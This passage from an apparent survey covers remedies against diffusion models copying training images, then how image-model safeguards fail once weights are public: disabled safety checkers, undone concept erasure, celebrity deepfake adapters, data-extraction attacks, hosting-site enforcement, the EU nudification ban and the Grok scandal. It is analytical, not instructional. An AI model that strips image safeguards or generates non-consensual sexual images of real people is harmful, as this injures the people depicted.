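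The table gives the 95th percentile of the SSCD score, which one image in twenty exceeds. The first test fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only 10,000 images. The second fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 images repeated 200 times each, plus 120,000 other images. The third used 500 prompts known to be memorized on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method of Ren and colleagues (2024) reduces the network's attention to trigger tokens.

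| Method | Small training set | Duplicated images | Known prompts | CLIP score, known prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.650 | 0.798 | 0.926 | 0.314 |
| Adjusted embedding (Wen et al.) | 0.385 | 0.604 | 0.901 | 0.309 |
| Reduced attention (Ren et al.) | 0.603 | 0.688 | 0.672 | 0.311 |
| Delayed CFG | 0.286 | 0.589 | 0.872 | 0.290 |
| Opposite guidance, then CFG | 0.381 | 0.692 | 0.868 | 0.287 |

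Jain and colleagues conclude that their method works in every setting, while earlier remedies work only in the settings their developers studied. The first two tests support this conclusion. On the known prompts, opposite guidance cut the average similarity from 0.551 to 0.261, about as much as Ren and colleagues' method did. But one image in twenty still scored above 0.868, well over the usual threshold for a copy, and the images matched their prompts less well than those from any other method in the table.

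Delayed CFG took 1.26 seconds per image, the same as ordinary sampling, against 2.86 seconds for the adjusted embedding. It also works without text. On a model fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes, delaying guidance lowered the 95th percentile from 0.370 to 0.302 and slightly improved FID. Ordinary prompts have no such drop, however, so a system must detect memorization before it delays guidance.

### The user's own prompt as a negative prompt

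Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, change both predictions in the CFG formula. When the detector flags a prompt, a language model (GPT-4 in their tests) suggests up to 25 rewordings, until one has a small enough difference at the first step. The sampler then guides towards the rewording and away from the original:

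$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{original}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{reworded}}-\epsilon_{\text{original}})$$

This is the negative-prompt formula with the user's own prompt as the negative prompt. The original prompt leads to the memorized image, so the sampler steers away from that prompt's prediction at every step. Adjusting the embedding happens only once, before sampling, and Chen and colleagues found that the difference can grow again later.

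For the prompt "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast", the language model suggested "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast". The new prompt lowered the first-step difference to 0.78, compared with 1.15 for the adjusted embedding, and its image matched the original request better.

The formula's two weights add up to 1, so whatever the two prompts have in common comes out as if there were no guidance. That may be why guiding away from the original prompt without a good rewording followed the request poorly in the tests. Combining the guidance with rewording gave a better balance between similarity and prompt match than the adjusted embedding, by a wide margin for whole-image copies and a smaller one for copies of part of an image. Each rewording takes about 0.9 seconds and costs about two cents, so a prompt that needs all 25 rewordings would add over 20 seconds and about 50 cents.

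### Changing only the copied region

When a model copies only part of an image, changing the guidance everywhere damages the rest. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) first finds the copied region. It measures curvature, or how sharply the difference between the two predictions responds to a small change in each element of the latent. In memorized images, curvature rises steeply near the end of sampling and stays in the same places from one step to the next. *TACO* averages it over the last two of 50 steps and smooths the result to map the copied region.

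The overlap between the map and the labelled region, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.942 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 0.922 for the best earlier method. Gu and colleagues chose each method's cut-off on the test images, so the absolute values are somewhat optimistic.

The map works only with another remedy, such as lower guidance, which it concentrates on the copied region. Besides the two methods of Jain and colleagues, Gu and colleagues used one by Han and colleagues (2025), which adjusts the starting noise to weaken the text's influence, either for a batch of images or for each image. Every method has a strength setting, and stronger settings reduce both copying and prompt match. The table therefore compares settings with nearly the same CLIP score, between 0.267 and 0.271, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without mitigation, the similarity was 0.511 and the CLIP score 0.300.

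| Method | Average similarity, alone | Average similarity, with TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed CFG | 0.298 | 0.250 |
| Opposite guidance | 0.280 | 0.268 |
| Adjusted starting noise, whole batch | 0.270 | 0.268 |
| Adjusted starting noise, each image | 0.221 | 0.189 |

TACO helps every method, but the choice of method matters more than the map. Applying any of the methods too strongly makes the images match the prompt poorly. For example, delayed CFG with TACO at its strongest setting lowered similarity to 0.049 but also lowered the CLIP score to 0.183.

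The sampler has to finish one image before it can map the copied region. Gu and colleagues made the map from the first image for each prompt and reused it for all ten images, which added 0.23 to 0.36 seconds per image. Locating the copied region takes about 2.4 seconds, so the added wait would be much longer for someone who wants only one image.

### Strengthening the text instead of weakening it

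Most of these remedies weaken the text's influence or delay it. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the prompt as a whole should instead have more influence. They attribute copying to attention that concentrates on a few tokens. Because a prompt describes many possible pictures, they argue, the model needs its words to draw one that differs from the training image.

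Their method acts inside the attention layers. In the first 5 of 50 steps, it spreads each patch's attention over neighbouring tokens with a bell-curve weighting. Throughout sampling, it also doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the weight of padding to a tenth. Padding is the filler tokens that bring a short prompt up to a fixed length.

Suppose a patch puts all its attention on one trigger word in the middle of a long prompt. Spreading that attention with a narrow bell curve leaves about 40% on the trigger word, and doubling all the attention values raises this to 80%. The trigger word then has less influence than before, although the prompt's words together have twice as much.

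Given a prompt for a blue guitar, the model drew a brown guitar and a blue pillow when attention was spread out but the words kept their normal weight. With the words at double weight, it drew a blue guitar. Across the test prompts, doubling the weight raised the CLIP score while similarity stayed about the same. With a wider bell curve, the method reached a similarity of 0.227 and a CLIP score of 0.273 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adjusting the starting noise for each image gave the same similarity but a lower CLIP score of 0.265.

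A second experiment asked whether copying stops simply because the difference between the two predictions gets shorter. Joo and colleagues used a variant of their method and exchanged either the length or the direction of the difference with that of the unmodified model:

| Direction of the difference | Length of the difference | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Unmodified model | 0.547 |
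| Unmodified model | Their method | 0.499 |
| Their method | Unmodified model | 0.343 |
| Their method | Their method | 0.346 |

Nearly all of the effect came from the direction of the difference. A long difference is thus a good sign of memorization, but shortening it is not the only way to prevent copying, and it worked only weakly in this experiment.

The disagreement with earlier work is smaller than it first appears. Changing the weights without spreading attention gave a similarity of 0.205, slightly lower than the full method's 0.209. Spreading attention mainly recovered image quality. Lowering the weight of padding also reduced both copying and prompt match, the same trade-off as in the other remedies. The full method still weakens part of the text conditioning, and its images match the prompt less well than the unmodified model's.

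The same settings worked without retuning on DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder and denoises pixels instead of latents. The share of images that reproduced a template fell from 38.9% to 20.1%, but ImageReward also dropped from 0.399 to 0.106. The test covered only 48 prompts.

### Limits of the tests

Nearly all of these results rest on the same few hundred prompts, mainly 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Researchers know these prompts because Webster's attack exposed them. That attack looks at what the model produces in one step, and the detector of Wen and colleagues also works from the first step, so the detector may do worse on memorized images that the attack missed. Some of the 2,000 "ordinary" prompts were captions from the training data, and Wen and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the model had not memorized them.

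Most of the remedies are meant to run only when a detector flags a prompt, so they don't help with prompts the detector misses. When Joo and colleagues applied their method to every memorized prompt, the average similarity fell from 0.549 to 0.208. It fell only to 0.348 when they applied the method just to prompts that Wen and colleagues' detector flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate.

SSCD compares whole images, so it can give a low score to a picture that copies one object or one corner of a training image. Chen and colleagues describe a more local measure, but it counts only images whose whole-image score is already above 0.5. An image in a living artist's style that matches no particular painting would also score low. The score can also be too high when two pictures show the same subject but neither copies the other.

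Results from different papers are hard to combine. Adjusting the starting noise for each image, with the same target, gave a similarity of 0.227 in Joo and colleagues' test and 0.198 in Gu and colleagues' test, at almost the same CLIP score. The tests used different versions of SSCD and slightly different guidance scales, and neither team compared its method with the other's.

All the sampling-time remedies also leave the memorized images in the weights. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) recovers training images from models that people have fine-tuned on a small set of pictures and shared online. It notes that sampling-time remedies do not weaken its attack when an attacker has the full weights and can run the network without the remedies.

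## Observations of what happens to safeguards once weights are public

Anyone with a model's weights can skip almost every safeguard described so far, including the remedies against copied training images. Researchers can't easily observe how often people do this on their own computers, so they have studied the websites where people share models and the documents that developers publish with their models. Hosted services, which run a model on a company's servers, offer a comparison.

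### Safeguards that run beside the weights

A weights file contains only the network's numbers, and a separate program has to run the denoising steps. Classifier-free guidance, negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE are all part of that program. On a hosted service, the company runs the program and controls what users receive. People who run the model themselves choose the program, so they can leave the safeguards out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as valuable to release with open weights, but trivial for anyone with the model to disable.

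The best-known example is the safety checker that shipped with Stable Diffusion in 2022, which compared the CLIP vector of each finished image with those of 20 stored concepts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that 17 of these concepts could block an image, all of them sexual. The other three, called "special care" concepts, only made the test stricter. The checker did not block violent images, even for people who kept it.

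The effects of concept erasure and filtered training data are part of the released weights, but users can change those weights. They usually do this with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a base model without replacing it. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

### Models that imitate real people

An adapter can teach a model to draw a particular person from as few as 20 pictures, on a consumer computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of one person, though one of those people had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 imitated women.

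Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models by hand, using the models' names and descriptions. They took the models from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, and left out those that few people had downloaded.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, models of real people | 11 | 799 |
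| FLUX models examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, models of real people | 186 | 1,085 |

Models of real people made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample. The Civitai sample contains only adapters, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference between the sites. About 96% of the 2,083 models of real people depicted women, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

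Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their labels show what uploaders advertise, not what the models can produce. The number of models meant for intimate images is especially uncertain. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", while 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid tags like "nude".

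Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total by a different method. Of the 221,304 Civitai adapters they collected data on in January 2025, 33,804 (15.27%) carried the site's "person of interest" flag. The two studies probably counted mostly the same models, so their totals should not be added. Wagner and Cetinic also used three language models to identify the people the adapters imitated. After discarding uncertain cases and merging duplicates, they counted 8,243 different people, of whom actors were the largest group.

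### Models made for prohibited content

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied more than models of real people. They read the rules of seven model-sharing sites and listed every service that at least one site prohibits or restricts. They then searched eight sites for 99 related keywords and had GPT-5 classify the results from titles, tags, descriptions and sample images. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 text-to-image models that advertised at least one listed service. About 76% offered sexual content, 38% infringed intellectual property, for instance by copying characters, and 4% offered violence, and a model could belong to more than one group.

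This definition of harm is broad and includes adult content that is legal in many countries. The count treats every version of a model, and every copy on another site, as a separate model. On 500 models that two experts also labelled, 88% of GPT-5's labels were correct, and it found 94% of the experts' labels.

The keyword search is a bigger source of error, because it misses models whose descriptions avoid the obvious words. It found only 935 models of real people, compared with more than 33,000 in each of the earlier surveys. Civitai had banned such models in the meantime, but a model named only after an actor would not match most keywords, so the lower number doesn't measure how well the ban worked.

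In the same data, 1,141 of the 23,947 models were complete models, and the rest were adapters, which rely on whatever program the user already runs. Only 45 of the complete models included the safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. These uploaders wanted to produce prohibited content, so the figures don't show how many ordinary users keep the checker.

Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models, along with 18 of the general-purpose models they were built from, on 34 harmful prompts. A vision-language model rated how harmful each image was from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07. The tailored models averaged 3.12 on all the prompts and 3.42 on the prompts that matched their advertised purpose. Part of the gap between 3.42 and 3.07 may come from the prompts, since the general-purpose models' average covers all 34. Tailoring seems to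 make the images more harmful, but the general-purpose models already produced a good deal of harmful content when asked.

### What download counts cannot show

Download counts don't measure how many images people make. Someone may download a file several times and never open it, or download it once, make thousands of images and share the file privately. Hawkins and colleagues note that the sites can't provide statistics on how many intimate images people generate, because the models run on computers around the world. Download counts also don't show whether users kept a safeguard switched on.

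Downloads are also concentrated. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, only 0.3% of the models, accounted for about 10% of the 14.9 million downloads. In the *Monet* data, the average was about 8,800 downloads per model, but a single model had 19 million, so the average is a poor guide to a typical model.

Evidence of actual harm has to come from the images people find. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, state that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is better evidence of misuse than any download count, though it does not show what share of users is responsible.

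Some people also use these models without downloading them. Two commercial services offered 3,930 of the models in *Monet* on their own servers, and neither publishes usage figures. Such a service controls the program, so it could enforce safeguards for all its customers. Wang and colleagues suggest SAFREE and Safe Text Embedding Guidance, among others. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only about 22% of the models with a known base were built on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, so the service would have to test the safeguards again on the models it offers.

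### Filtering and erasure before release

Developers can act before anyone downloads the weights. Casper and colleagues reviewed what the developers of 16 widely used open-weight models or model families report about five kinds of safeguard, including filtered training data, resistance to tampering and tests of how easily others can undo the protection. Ten were mainly language models. The other six generate images or video, and earlier research had linked them to deepfakes. (The paper's text counts five of these, but its table lists six.)

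Of the six, only the reports on FLUX and Alibaba's Wan video models mentioned filtering training data for safety, in one to three sentences each, and none mentioned any of the other four safeguards. The review leaves out external filters, so it does not count Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Casper and colleagues also stress that a developer may have taken measures without reporting them, so the review shows how little outsiders can learn about what was done.

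Filtering the training data is harder to undo than a checker, because the user has nothing to switch off. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where removing whole scientific fields from the training data gave fairly durable protection but removing simple tendencies such as toxicity did not. Nudity may be more like toxicity, since a model can learn a great deal about bodies from harmless pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.0 did only slightly better than version 1.4 on I2P's sexual prompts, which is consistent with this. Filtering also can't address likeness well, because an ordinary portrait is harmless until someone uses it to imitate a person without consent.

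Erasing a concept from a trained model takes less computation than training a new one. But attack prompts can still recover some of the content, even in few-step models, and further training can undo the edit. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences in independent tests, mostly on language models, withstood only several hundred steps of training designed to break them. Developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps or more.

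Erasure still stops people who use the model as released, who may be the majority. But if one person undoes it and uploads the result to a model-sharing site, everyone else can download that version without any special skill.

### Enforcement by the sites that host models

The hosting sites are therefore an obvious place to intervene, and some of their efforts have worked. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors, and took this as a sign that sites can enforce a rule when they try. But Wang and colleagues later placed 1,105 models from the eight sites in a category for sexual content involving minors that also covers non-realistic images.

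Rules on real people were weaker at first. Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet nearly 200 of the models in the sample broke or probably broke it. Civitai's rules applied to the images on its pages, so a model could stay up if its sample images were modest. In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. According to a journalist's investigation cited by Wagner and Cetinic, about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face, where they also violated the rules. That would equal about 15% of the 33,804 adapters counted earlier. Neither site can remove copies on private computers.

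*Monet* studied another tightening of Civitai's rules, on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of Civitai models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. Almost half of the study's models with a creation date in April 2025 are from that day. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration by developers. A bulk copy by the archive's users seems at least as likely, since thousands of developers are unlikely to have acted on the same day. The number of new prohibited models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

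The study reports that 40.76% of the models were mirrored across sites, but 8,318 of those 9,760 copies are on the archive, which holds only models from elsewhere. On the other seven sites, about 9% of the models were mirrors. The study also reports that 11.99% remained available after a ban, but that is a share of the archive's models (997 of 8,318). Those 997 models are about 4% of the whole collection.

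Still, anyone can download 997 banned models, which shows the limit of action by a single site. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share identifiers of banned files, which would catch exact copies but not altered ones. Acting against the busiest accounts might also help. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, and all 3,820 files that the archive stored on Hugging Face came from 424 accounts.

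### The EU ban on AI-made intimate images

A law can reach companies and people that no hosting site controls. On 2 December 2026, a new prohibition in the EU's AI Act began to apply (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (text quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

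The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. This requirement suits an app or a hosted service better than a weights file, because a developer can ship a safety checker with the weights but others can run the weights without it. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such a checker is adequate. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

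Enforcement has started with large intermediaries. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility for enforcing the ban, but UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarizes a Politico article, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their authorities and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The same article cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day.

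One day is too early to judge the law. It will probably work better against businesses that need app stores, advertising and payment services than against people who have downloaded a model, although its wording covers use as well as supply.

### Grok and the limits of hosting

The EU adopted the ban after a scandal over a hosted system. In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok edit pictures of real people into sexualised images, at a rate of 6,700 an hour by one estimate. xAI, which makes Grok, then added restrictions, and could apply them to all users at once because the model ran on its own servers. Google could pause Gemini's images of people in 2024 for the same reason. Nobody can do this for a published model, because existing copies keep working as before.

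Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people after the restrictions, even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok's platform. The June report concerns the hosting of images, not the generation of new ones.

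Hosting also gives a regulator a company to question. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and used its legal powers to obtain information from X. In October it said it would now determine whether X had met its duties, but it had not yet published a finding. By then the company, renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped users of the separate Grok service from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. That measure came nine months after the scandal and applied only in the UK. A company that hosts a model can fix it quickly if it has a reason to, but outsiders can't inspect the fix.

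### The case for open weights

Most of what researchers know about safeguards comes from open-weight models. Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE and the erasure methods all need access to noise predictions, text embeddings or weights, which hosted services rarely expose. Published weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat a test on the same model, which was not guaranteed for the audits of DALL-E 2.

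Control over safeguards has legitimate uses too, for example in art and medicine. People who run the model themselves can remove a term from Safe Latent Diffusion's list or replace a weak checker with a better one, while on a hosted service the company makes those choices.

Casper and colleagues list wider benefits, such as faster innovation and less concentrated power, and say it is unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed models. The surveys of how people use open models are mixed. About 84% of the models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand were neither models of real people nor openly sexual, although a model's name can hide its purpose. But on Civitai, the share of images the site rated not safe for work rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024.

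Staged release is a possible compromise. The developer first offers the model to a limited group or through a hosted service, watches how people misuse it, and improves the training data or the weights before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of documents and found no mention of this practice.
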